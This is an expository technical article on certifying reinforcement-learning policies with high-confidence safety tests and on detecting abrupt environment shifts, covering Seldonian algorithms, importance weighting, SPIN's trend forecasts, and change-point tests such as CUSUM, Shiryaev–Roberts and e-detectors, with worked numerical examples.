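# Detecting abrupt environment shifts and re-certifying policies with high confidence

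## What does it mean to certify a policy, and what is an abrupt shift?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns reward. Researchers have tried it on insulin dosing, targeted advertising and robot control, where there is usually already an acceptable way to make the decisions. A newly learned rule may do better or worse than the existing one, and running it to find out can lose money or injure people. One line of research therefore uses a statistical test that certifies the new rule for use only if past data show, at a confidence level the user picks, that it performs at least as well as the old one. The test works as long as the rule will run in the same environment that produced the data. If a robot breaks a joint or a technician swaps a sensor, the environment has changed and the certification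 no longer applies.

### Episodes, returns and policies

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The MDP fixes the probabilities of the reward and the next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run of the task is an episode, and its return is the total reward collected, often with later rewards discounted. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses a diabetes simulation in which an episode is one day and the policy is a formula for the insulin a person injects before a meal.

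In the simplest case, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a policy's expected return is its success rate. Suppose there are two policies for such a task. Policy B, the trusted "safe policy", succeeds in 50% of episodes. Policy A is newly learned and succeeds in 80%, though nobody knows this yet.

An MDP is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) models a changing world as a sequence of MDPs, one for each episode. The states and actions stay the same, but the transition probabilities and rewards may differ from one episode to the next. A policy's expected return can therefore differ between episodes too, and ρ(π, i) denotes the expected return of policy π in episode i.

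### The guarantee and the test behind it

Let D be the data from all finished episodes and j a future episode. An algorithm that turns D into a policy gives the safe-policy guarantee if

Pr( ρ(new, j) ≥ ρ(safe, j) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where "new" is whatever policy the algorithm returns and α is the user's tolerance for error, commonly 0.05. The data are the only source of randomness here. A given policy either is worse than the safe one or is not, as Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, point out, so the 95% belongs to the procedure and not to any single policy that comes out of it.

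The guarantee concerns expected returns, so a certified policy can still fail in many individual episodes. It also doesn't mean that 95% of the candidates that pass are sound. If a candidate passes the test on only one data set in ten, half of the candidates that pass could be bad without exceeding a 5% limit.

Algorithms that satisfy a constraint of this type go by the name Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In the general form the user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves badly, and the algorithm must return a solution with g above zero at most a fraction α of the time. For the safe-policy guarantee, g is the safe policy's expected return minus the new policy's. Most Seldonian algorithms follow one template:

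1. Split the finished episodes into a search set and a test set. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put one fifth in the first and four fifths in the second.
2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy. Any learning method will do, but it pays to look for a policy that is likely to pass; Chandak and colleagues take the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its return.
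3. Run the safety test on the test set. In the version by Chandak and colleagues, this means a lower bound on the candidate's return and an upper bound on the safe policy's, each with error probability α/2, so that the two together err with probability at most α.
4. Deploy the candidate if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound. If not, keep the safe policy, gather more episodes and try again.

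The fourth step requires a fallback. Seldonian algorithms can return "No Solution Found" when there is too little data, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework suits problems where this answer is acceptable, typically because an existing policy can stay in use.

The split in the first step matters more than it may seem. Suppose the search tried 20 candidates, all worse than B, and tested each on the same data at the 5% level. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe the same trap: picking the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours the estimates that understate risk. Separate test data avoid this, because the search never touched them. (With a short list of candidates fixed in advance, one can instead test all of them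 on the same data at the stricter level α divided by their number.)

Suppose we could run policies A and B for 100 test episodes each, and observed success rates of exactly 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a limited range, gives a margin of error of r·√(ln(1/a)/(2n)), where r is the range of a single outcome, n is the number of episodes and a is the error probability. With r = 1, n = 100 and a = 0.025, the margin is 0.136. A's lower bound is then 0.664, just above B's upper bound of 0.636, so A narrowly passes the safety test.

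Bounds like Hoeffding's are safe but require a lot of data. In a synthetic regression problem from the 2017 paper by Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm built on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, while a variant built on Student's t-test needed around 1,500. The t-test assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true. Algorithms that rely on such approximations are called "quasi-Seldonian", and their error rate is approximately α.

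Across 200 simulated trials of the diabetes task, Thomas and colleagues found that their Seldonian algorithm never changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common, and that it improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split, search and test in language-model training to bound the expected harmfulness of a model's responses.

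The error probability α applies to each test, but a system that keeps improving its policy runs many tests. The 2015 paper bounded the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2α. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kα, capped at 1. At the 5% level, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer provides any guarantee.

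### Judging a policy without running it

In the example above, A was run before it was certified, which is what certification is meant to avoid. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) starts from the observation that executing a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. The operator does have a record of B, and importance weighting uses it to estimate how well A would perform. Each episode counts more heavily if A would have been likelier than B to act that way, and less heavily if A would have been less likely.

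Suppose each episode consists of one choice between two actions, x and y. Action x succeeds 40% of the time and action y 90%. B chooses x with probability 0.8, which gives it a success rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. A chooses x with probability 0.2, which gives 0.80. A typical record of 100 episodes under B looks like this:

| Action | Probability under B | Probability under A | Weight (A ÷ B) | Episodes | Successes | Weighted successes |
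|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 80 | 32 | 8 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 | 18 | 72 |

The weighted successes add up to 80 in 100 episodes, which gives A's true success rate of 0.80 without running A.

The weighted estimate is noisier. Of the 80 weighted successes, 72 come from 20 episodes, and a single weighted outcome can now be as large as 4. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to that maximum, from 0.136 to 0.543, so the lower bound for A drops to about 0.26 and A fails the test it passed before. Certifying A from B's record alone would take a little over 500 episodes of B.

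The problem is much worse in longer episodes, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Ten choices of y in a row would have a weight of 4¹⁰, which is more than a million. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, notes that the estimate remains unbiased but its variance can become unbounded as episodes lengthen. In practice, this favours candidates that differ little from the policy in use. When *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) compared estimators on a standard benchmark, plain importance weighting could not justify accepting a policy that differed too much from the one in use.

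The method also requires that B have some chance of taking every action that A might take, because otherwise the record contains no evidence about those actions. It requires knowing B's probabilities too. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives the example of medical records in which the doctors' rule for choosing treatments is unknown, which makes the ratio impossible to compute.

### What the certificate takes for granted

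The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. When we divide an episode's probability under A by its probability under B, the environment's probabilities, which are unknown, cancel, so a ratio of action probabilities suffices. They cancel only if A will face the same environment that B faced. Prinster and colleagues rely on the candidate's choice of actions being the only difference between past and future data, and they note in a footnote that this holds if the environment is stationary.

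In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate when the stationary model does not fit exactly, and mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. "Approximate" is accurate for small departures from the model but understates the error a large one can cause, as the two-action task shows. Suppose a replacement sensor makes x somewhat easier and y much harder, so that x now succeeds about 57% of the time and y about 23%. B, which mostly chooses x, still succeeds in 50% of episodes, but A now succeeds in 30%. Reweighting B's old record still gives 0.80 for A, and more episodes from before the change would only tighten the interval around the wrong number.

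### Drift and jumps

Some assumption about change is unavoidable. Chandak and colleagues observe that if the environment can change in any way between today and tomorrow, tomorrow's return could be anything between the lowest and highest possible values, whatever today's data look like. They assume smooth drift, in which every policy's performance follows a regular trend. For example, a robot's motor friction gradually increases, its battery loses capacity, or a customer's interests slowly change. Old data are then out of date but still useful because they show the trend, and their algorithm, SPIN, runs its safety test on a forecast of that trend. They explicitly exclude jumps, such as when a robot suffers physical damage, gets upgraded sensors or meets a completely new task.

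A piecewise-stationary environment stays fixed for a stretch, then jumps to another fixed regime. The first episode or step of the new regime is the change-point. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) uses this kind of model. The learner is not told when change-points occur or how many regimes there are, and successive regimes may have nothing in common. A regime may also return. The paper's example is a person who learns to walk on crutches after an accident and goes back to a normal gait after recovery.

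Abrupt shifts are harder to handle than smooth drift in that data from before a change-point may be worthless or misleading afterwards. They are easier in that the environment is stationary between change-points, so the Seldonian template applies unchanged within each stretch, provided that one knows where the stretch began.

### A shift from 80% to 30%

Suppose that A passed its safety test and has run for 900 episodes at a success rate of 80%. An unannounced shift cuts the rate to 30%, while B would still succeed in 50% of episodes. Each further episode with A now yields 0.2 fewer successes on average than one with B. A's pooled success rate falls too slowly to detect the shift promptly. It is still 75% after 100 episodes under the new conditions, and would take 1,350 to fall to 50%.

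The operator therefore first needs to detect the shift quickly. An online change-point test such as CUSUM does this by checking results as they arrive and raising an alarm when recent ones no longer fit the old regime. An oversensitive test can make the operator switch to B while A is still sound, which loses 0.3 successes per episode.

The second task is to act safely before the alarm, when A is failing and nobody has noticed, and just after it, when there is very little data about the new regime. The obvious response is to fall back to B, which works in this example because B's success rate happens to hold up after the shift. In other cases, a broken joint may well hurt the trusted policy too.

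The third task is to re-certify: policy A, or a newly learned candidate, must pass the safety test on episodes from the new regime. When the alarm goes off, there may be only a few dozen of these, most of them produced by the policy that just failed.

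## Why do trend forecasts fail when performance jumps?

SPIN, the algorithm by Chandak and colleagues that runs its safety test on a forecast, works fairly well under gradual drift. But after a sudden drop in performance, a trend forecast is first too high and later too low, and its confidence interval does not account for either error.

### How SPIN tests a forecast

SPIN keeps the Seldonian template, but it tests a policy's return in future episodes instead of its average return in past ones.

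1. For each past episode, SPIN estimates what the policy's return would have been. It uses per-decision importance weighting, which multiplies each reward only by the action-probability ratios up to that step, so that later choices add no noise to earlier rewards.
2. It fits a regression to these estimates, with the episode number as the only input. The curve could be a straight line, but the paper mostly uses a sum of sine and cosine waves, known as a Fourier basis.
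3. It extends the curve to the episodes in which the new policy would run.
4. It puts an interval around the forecast with a procedure called the wild bootstrap. This flips the signs of the regression's errors at random, refits the curve many times, and uses the variation in the resulting forecasts to set the width of the interval.
5. It compares the candidate's lower bound with the safe policy's upper bound, as before. The safe policy needs a forecast too, because its return may also drift.

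SPIN needs only one series of numbers for each policy, not a model of the environment. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduced its forecasting steps in Prognosticator, an earlier algorithm without a safety test. If the curve in the second step is a horizontal line, the forecast is the average of the past estimates, and SPIN reduces to a test that assumes a stationary environment.

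### The smoothness assumption

SPIN's guarantee depends on an assumption about every policy's performance. Let Mᵢ be the environment in episode i. For each policy π there must be fixed coefficients w such that

ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)·w + ξᵢ

for all past episodes and for the future ones in the forecast. Here φ(i) is a short list of functions of the episode number, such as sine waves, and ξᵢ is independent noise with mean zero. The same coefficients have to hold before and after today. If they do, and φ is a Fourier basis, the interval's coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of episodes grows. SPIN is therefore only approximately safe at any finite sample size, even if its assumption is exactly true.

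Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN is not guaranteed to be safe when the series has jumps or breaks. They suggest using goodness-of-fit tests to check whether it is reasonable to assume there are none before using the method. Such a test may well reveal a jump already in the record, but it can't rule out a future one.

One might hope to avoid an assumption about performance by limiting how fast the environment itself can change. Earlier work did this. Let ε_P be the largest change in the transition probabilities from one episode to the next (the sum of absolute differences, for any state and action), ε_R the largest change in an expected reward, R_max the largest reward in absolute value, and γ the discount factor. SPIN's paper proves that the expected return of any policy then changes by at most

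L = γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)² + ε_R/(1−γ)

per episode. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.01 and ε_R = 0, this gives L = 99. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so the bound says almost nothing about tomorrow, and over three episodes it allows any change at all.

The paper uses an example with γ = 0 to show that the bound is tight. The first term vanishes there, so the example doesn't show how loose the figure of 99 is, but a simple case suggests that it isn't very loose. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright and −1 per step once it has fallen, and it can't get up again. If it never falls, its return is 100. If the chance of falling rises from zero to 0.5% per step, which corresponds to ε_P = 0.01, the expected return drops to about 34. A barely noticeable change in the environment can thus cause a large jump in performance, which is why the paper places the smoothness assumption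 on performance directly.

### A straight line through a jump

In the earlier example, policy A fell from 80% to 30% while policy B stayed at 50%. Suppose the operator fits a straight line to the last 100 episodes and extends it one episode ahead. To isolate the effect of the jump, we ignore noise and set each episode's return to its expected value. The forecast for B is then always 0.50. After the shift, the correct forecast for A is always 0.30.

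| Episodes since the shift | Straight-line forecast for A | Plain average of the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 33 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 66 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The trend line's forecast for A stays above B's 0.50 until the 18th episode of the new regime. The error in the first row is unavoidable because no test can cover the first episode after an unannounced shift (a later section gives the proof). The trend line reacts much faster than the plain average, which takes 60 episodes to fall to 0.50, but it then overshoots. After 50 episodes its forecast is 0.17, well below the true value.

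Trend forecasts fail when performance jumps because they are weighted sums of past returns, and some of the weights are negative. In a window of 100 episodes, numbered from oldest to newest, episode i has weight (i − 34)/1650. The newest episode has weight 0.04, the 34th has weight 0, and the oldest has weight −0.02. A high return early in the window tilts the fitted line downward, which lowers the forecast.

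The weights add up to 1. After m episodes of the new regime, the new episodes have a combined weight of m(133 − m)/3300 and the old episodes have the rest. At m = 10 the old episodes still have 63% of the weight, which pulls the forecast up. At m = 33 their weights sum to zero and the forecast happens to be right. After that their combined weight is negative, so A's good results before the shift push the forecast down. In effect, the line fits a steady decline to a single drop and extends that decline. The forecast recovers only when the old episodes have left the window.

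The Prognosticator paper also notes that, because of the negative weights, a search for the policy with the best forecast may try to minimise performance on some past episodes. This makes sense if performance follows a steady trend, but after a jump it favours policies because they did badly in a regime that has ended.

For policy A, a forecast that is too low does no harm, because A is worse than B anyway. Overshoot is more dangerous when performance jumps up. Suppose a third policy succeeds in 20% of episodes before the shift and 45% after it. Between the 46th and 87th episodes of the new regime, its forecast success rate is above 50%, peaking at 53.5%. The operator would then choose it over B, although B is still the better policy.

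The bootstrap interval measures only how much the forecast would vary if the noise had been different. Every refit uses the same kind of curve and so has the same bias, which the interval does not account for. If we put ordinary success-or-failure noise back into the example, the 95% interval for A after 10 episodes of the new regime runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.80, which excludes the true value of 0.30.

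More data makes this worse. With a window of 1,000 episodes, 100 of them after the shift, the forecast is again 0.61, but the interval shrinks to roughly 0.56 to 0.67, which is now entirely above B's true success rate. The forecast also takes 173 episodes to fall below 0.50, instead of 18 with the shorter window.

### SPIN's results under smooth change

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the reward for each product rises and falls in a seasonal cycle. The safe policy recommends products in proportion to their initial rewards. They compared SPIN with a similar safety test that assumes stationarity, and with a version that forecasts but has no safety test. They tried four speeds of change, where 0 is a stationary environment, and averaged the results over 1,000 random settings of each algorithm. The table shows the percentage rate at which each one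 violated the safety constraint. The target was 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes stationarity | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 19.8 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 38.6 |

SPIN stays close to the target, though slightly above it at the two higher speeds. A small excess is unsurprising because bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage in finite samples, SPIN reuses test data across safety tests, and some settings deliberately used too few waves to fit the true cycle.

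The test that assumes stationarity did worst when the environment changed at the slowest nonzero speed. The paper's explanation is that fast change makes past returns vary more, which widens the intervals and leaves the safe policy in place more often. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow around an outdated average. The 1,000-episode window in the example above fails similarly.

Guarding against drift reduced improvement when the environment was stationary. In that setting, SPIN improved on the safe policy by 0.62 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. At speed 1, SPIN improved more, by 0.28 compared with 0.12.

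These results are good evidence that SPIN can handle smooth change, though a seasonal cycle is close to the ideal case for fitting a sum of waves. A harder test used simulated diabetes patients whose body parameters oscillated between two known settings, so no policy's performance followed the assumed curve exactly. SPIN's violation rate was again near 5%. But this variation was also recurring, and neither experiment tested what happens when performance jumps to a new level and stays there.

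### What economists found about forecast failure

Economic forecasters have the same problem. The economies they model mostly evolve gradually but occasionally shift abruptly, for instance after a change in the law or a financial crisis. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) divide forecast errors into seven sources, such as omitted variables, measurement errors and imprecise estimates, and examine which of them make forecasts too high or too low on average. They conclude that the main cause of forecast failure is the unanticipated location shift, a sudden change in the level around which a series varies.

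Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, add that a badly specified model rarely causes forecast failure by itself. SPIN's results fit this pattern, since SPIN did well with too few waves in its curve as long as the environment changed smoothly.

The errors after a location shift can also persist. Many standard economic models pull each forecast back towards a long-run average. Clements and Hendry show that when this average shifts and the forecaster keeps the old estimate, the expected error one period later is just as large as the first. New observations enter the model, but its forecasts are still pulled towards the old average. In the running example, this would correspond to a forecast of 0.80 for policy A, episode after episode. A line refitted after every episode avoids this constant error, but it still gives all the wrong values in the table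 above.

Whether a series has a "break" also depends on the model. Clements and Hendry give the example of a regression that fails when its coefficients change. If the forecaster adds a variable that is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and lets the coefficients depend on this variable, one equation fits the whole series. The same would work for SPIN. If the functions in φ include a step at the right episode, a fall from 80% to 30% satisfies the smoothness assumption exactly. But the operator would need to know when the step occurred, and before it occurs there is no data for estimating its size.

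A cruder forecast can adapt to a shift even if the forecaster doesn't know what changed. For a series that varies around a fixed level, it predicts that the next value will equal the last one, so it reflects the new level one period after a shift. Clements and Hendry analyse a version for economic series that tend to grow, which predicts that the next change will equal the last change. This version recovers from a shift much faster than the standard model.

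This robustness has two limitations. The forecast inherits the noise in the last observation, which doubles that noise's contribution to the error variance. And if the shift comes after the forecast, the crude method does no better than the standard one. The paper acknowledges that the method tracks outcomes after the event and doesn't really forecast them.

Each episode in the running example is either a success or a failure, so a useful version would average the last few. Once ten episodes have passed since the shift, the average of the last ten has an expected value of 0.30 for A, whereas the straight line gives 0.61. However, the ten-episode average has a standard error of about 0.14, so it removes a large bias but adds a lot of noise.

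### How much of the old data to keep

Keeping some data from before a break can lower a forecast's mean squared error, although the usual advice is to estimate from the new data alone. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that old observations introduce bias but reduce variance, and that the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias. In the paper's regression model, it is better to keep more old data when the break is small, when few new observations are available, and when the noise is greater after the break than before.

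Suppose A's success rate had fallen only from 80% to 70%, and the operator had ten episodes from the new regime. Their average would estimate the new success rate with a mean squared error of 0.021. Adding the last 20 episodes from before the shift would reduce the error to 0.010. For the fall to 30%, adding the same 20 episodes would raise the error from 0.021 to 0.117.

Exploiting this trade-off requires knowing when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations for each of several kinds of break to test how well forecasters could do without knowing either. In samples of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, a standard method placed the break at about the 62nd on average. With 200 observations and a break after the 100th, the average estimate was 98 or 99. Breaks near the end of a short sample are thus hard to date, and an operator who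 wants to react quickly always faces a recent break. Partly because of such errors, a method that calculated how much old data to keep generally did slightly worse than simply using the data after the estimated break.

More basically, this argument does not carry over to safety tests because they need an interval that contains the truth with a stated probability, whereas a forecast can sensibly aim for a small mean squared error. In the example with the small shift, the 30 episodes together give an average estimate of 0.77 for a policy that now succeeds in 70% of episodes. The larger sample gives a narrower interval, but one centred too high. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, report that even a short sliding window can be so biased that its confidence interval is invalid. A later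 section examines how much contamination from old episodes a re-certification sample can tolerate.

### What later methods assume about jumps

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation (2021)* extends SPIN by applying its regression and bootstrap to the whole distribution of returns. It forecasts the probability that a return will fall below each of several thresholds, which helps if the operator cares about rare bad episodes as well as the average. Like SPIN, it assumes that change is smooth.

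*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments (2023)* drops a different restriction, SPIN's requirement that the policy's actions have no influence on how the environment changes. Instead of smoothness, it assumes "higher-order stationarity", which roughly means that the environment may change but the way it changes stays the same. A one-off event like a broken sensor would presumably violate this assumption too, since the record contains no earlier instance from which to learn a pattern. The method also provides no confidence intervals. The paper acknowledges that practitioners may face a tough choice between an interval that assumes stationarity and an estimate for a changing environment that has no interval.

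Liu and colleagues allow for jumps by assuming that rewards are piecewise-stationary. They aim to evaluate a policy in the current regime. They use old data only to predict rewards, then use new data to measure and correct the prediction error.

In the two-action task from the first section, for example, the old data predict a success rate of 0.80 for A, which chooses y in four episodes out of five. In new episodes under A, x succeeds about 17 percentage points more often than predicted and y about 67 points less often. The average correction is 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.67, or about −0.50. Adding it to 0.80 gives the correct value of 0.30. The correction removes the bias no matter how bad the old predictions are.

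Bad predictions add noise. In this example the variance per episode is 0.30, compared with 0.21 if the operator ignored the old data. Liu and colleagues therefore fit a second regression to the new data. This regression rescales the old predictions, or largely ignores them if they have become useless. It introduces a small bias that vanishes as the new sample grows. Their confidence interval is valid only for large samples, which an operator will not have soon after a shift.

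Their method also assumes the change-points are known, which is reasonable if conditions change on a schedule, such as daily or weekly. In the running example, the operator has to infer from A's results that a shift has happened, and roughly when.

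## How does an online change-point test work?

After every episode, an online change-point test compares two explanations of the record so far, one in which the environment never changed and one in which it changed abruptly at some earlier episode. Tests differ mainly in how much the operator must specify about the environment before and after the change. The simplest test requires both to be known exactly, and the more general tests reuse its arithmetic.

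### CUSUM

Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, at first to spot faults in manufacturing. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, review the main methods. The classic one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page introduced in 1954. It gives each episode a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

L_t = ln( probability of the outcome in the new regime ÷ probability in the old regime )

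For policy A's fall from 80% to 30%, a success scores ln(0.3/0.8) = −0.98, and a failure scores ln(0.7/0.2) = +1.25.

If we suspected that the shift came at one particular episode, we would add up the scores from there onwards. We don't know when it came, so CUSUM takes the largest such sum over all possible starting points, or 0 if all of them are negative. This requires no search, because a new episode changes every one of these sums by the same amount. The maximum follows the rule

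W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + L_t), with W_0 = 0,

and the alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold h. We use h = ln 1000 = 6.91. At that level, the outcomes since some starting point are 1,000 times likelier in the new regime than in the old one. From W = 0, five failures in a row bring W to 6.26 and a sixth brings it to 7.52, so six failures in a row always raise the alarm.

While A is sound, the average score is 0.8 × (−0.98) + 0.2 × 1.25 = −0.53, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, the average score is +0.58, and W reaches the threshold in about a dozen episodes.

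Before a change, W stays near zero but has a positive mean, because it can't be negative and every failure raises it by 1.25. In this example, W is exactly zero after about 59% of episodes and averages about 0.54.

CUSUM also gives a rough date for the shift, the first episode after W was last at zero. Statisticians usually measure false alarms by the average run length (ARL), the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. When both regimes are known, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all tests with the same ARL. Wang and Xie credit this result to Lorden for very long run lengths and to Moustakides in general.

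### Shiryaev's test and the Shiryaev–Roberts test

Sometimes the operator has an idea of how often shifts happen. Shiryaev's approach, from 1963, turns this into a prior on the change time. Suppose that each episode has a probability q of being the first of the new regime, if the shift hasn't happened yet. Let p_t be the probability, given the record, that it has happened by episode t, and let Λ_t be the likelihood ratio itself, which is 3.5 for a failure and 0.375 for a success. Bayes' rule gives an update in two steps:

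1. Before the outcome, p′ = p_{t−1} + (1 − p_{t−1})·q.
2. After the outcome, p_t = p′Λ_t / (p′Λ_t + 1 − p′).

With a prior, the operator can calculate the probability that an alarm is right. If the alarm goes off when p_t reaches 0.95, then at most 5% of alarms are false, averaged over the prior. The operator can also use p_t to choose a policy for the next episode alone. If the shift has happened, A averages 0.2 fewer successes than B, and if it hasn't, A averages 0.3 more, so B is the better choice once p_t exceeds 0.6.

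These statements are only as accurate as q. Starting from p = 0, six failures in a row raise p to 96% if shifts occur once in 100 episodes on average, but only to 72% if they occur once in 1,000. Few operators can tell these two rates apart, since they may never have seen a shift.

The Shiryaev–Roberts test removes the prior. If we divide the odds p_t/(1 − p_t) by q and let q shrink to zero, the two steps reduce to

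R_t = (1 + R_{t−1})·Λ_t, with R_0 = 0.

R is the sum of the likelihood ratios over all possible starting points, while CUSUM uses only the largest ratio. The table shows both tests on one possible series of outcomes after the shift. The exponential of W puts CUSUM on the same scale as R, and both thresholds are 1,000.

| Episode of the new regime | Outcome | W | Exponential of W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
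| 1 | failure | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | failure | 2.51 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| 3 | success | 1.52 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | failure | 2.78 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| 5 | failure | 4.03 | 56.3 | 92.7 |
| 6 | failure | 5.28 | 197 | 328 |
| 7 | success | 4.30 | 73.9 | 123 |
| 8 | failure | 5.55 | 259 | 435 |
| 9 | failure | 6.81 | 905 | 1,527 (alarm) |
| 10 | failure | 8.06 | 3,167 (alarm) | |

Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm one episode earlier than CUSUM here. With equal thresholds it never raises it later, because it sums positive terms while CUSUM takes only the largest of them, and the sum is at least as large. It also raises more false alarms at the same threshold, so the earlier alarm alone doesn't make it the better test.

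### When the new regime is unknown

An operator usually has a long record of the old regime and none of the new one, and so has to guess the new success rate. A wrong guess can keep CUSUM from reliably detecting the change. Suppose we keep the scores above, which assume a fall to 30%, but A's success rate falls to 60%. The average score is then 0.6 × (−0.98) + 0.4 × 1.25 = −0.09. W still drifts towards zero, and only an unlucky run of failures will raise the alarm. The same happens for any new success rate above about 56%.

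The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates the new success rate from the outcomes, so it doesn't have to be guessed beforehand. For every possible starting point of the change, the test finds the success rate that best explains the outcomes since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. It then takes the largest of these values. For a stretch of six failures, the best-fitting success rate is 0, which gives 6 × ln 5 = 9.66, compared with 7.52 for CUSUM. A rate chosen after seeing the outcomes always fits at least as well as one fixed beforehand, so the larger value doesn't mean stronger evidence, and the GLR test needs a higher threshold for the same ARL.

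The fit depends on the starting point, so the test has no simple update like CUSUM's, and the computation per episode grows with the length of the record. A common remedy is to consider only starting points within a recent window. Wang and Xie explain that the window must be longer if the new regime may be closer to the old one, and the operator doesn't know how close it will be. They also describe two approaches that need less computation. One runs several CUSUMs side by side, each with a different guess about the new regime, and the other updates a single guess as data arrive.

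### When neither regime is known

The old success rate is also an estimate, so a second type of scan compares the data before and after every possible split. For each split, it computes a confidence interval for the mean return on each side and raises the alarm if the two intervals don't overlap.

A record of 1,000 episodes is difficult to test because it contains 500,500 stretches of consecutive episodes, each with its own interval. A crude solution is to divide the error probability among all the intervals, as we would among several candidate policies tested on the same data. To keep the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 episodes to at most 5%, we give each interval an error probability of one in ten million. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.097 for A's first 900 episodes. If the outcomes match their expected values, the intervals around 0.80 and 0.30 stop overlapping after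 52 episodes of the new regime.

That is about four times as long as CUSUM takes. Part of the difference comes from knowing neither regime, and part from a stricter limit on false alarms. Better intervals use the heavy overlap between stretches. Maillard published a scan of this kind in 2019 for returns with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The original proof that its intervals hold for all splits and times at once was incomplete, as Shekhar and Ramdas note in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023). Maillard's corrected version has slightly wider intervals.

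Bayesian online detection uses a prior over when changes occur and keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of episodes since the last change. After each episode, the current run either continues, with probability 1 − q, or ends and a new one begins, with probability q. The method then multiplies each run length's probability by the probability of the latest outcome given that run's data, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

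Suppose each new run starts with a uniform prior on its success rate. Six failures in a row then have a probability of 1/7 if a new run has just begun, but only about 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, if a run of 900 episodes with an 80% success rate is continuing. The failures are therefore over 2,200 times more likely under a new run, and the calculation doesn't require specifying the fall to 30% in advance. The run-length probabilities also show which recent episodes probably belong to the new regime, which the operator will need to know for re-certification.

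As with Shiryaev's test, these probabilities depend on the prior, and they don't by themselves limit how often false alarms occur. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) reports that Alami and colleagues proved such limits in 2020 for a restarted version of the method, under certain modelling assumptions.

### E-detectors

The tests described so far require either a probability model of the returns or intervals that cover many stretches at once. E-detectors require neither. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced them in *E-detectors* (2023) for cases where the operator knows something about the average return in the old regime but not the full distribution of returns.

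The idea is easiest to understand as a bet, an interpretation that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) develop in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Suppose a gambler stakes her money on each episode of A. Every unit staked returns 3.5 if the episode fails and 0.375 if it succeeds. While A succeeds in 80% of episodes, the expected return on a unit is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1, so the bet is fair and she can't expect to get richer. After the shift, the expected return is 2.56 and her wealth soon grows quickly, so large wealth is evidence that A no longer succeeds in 80% of episodes.

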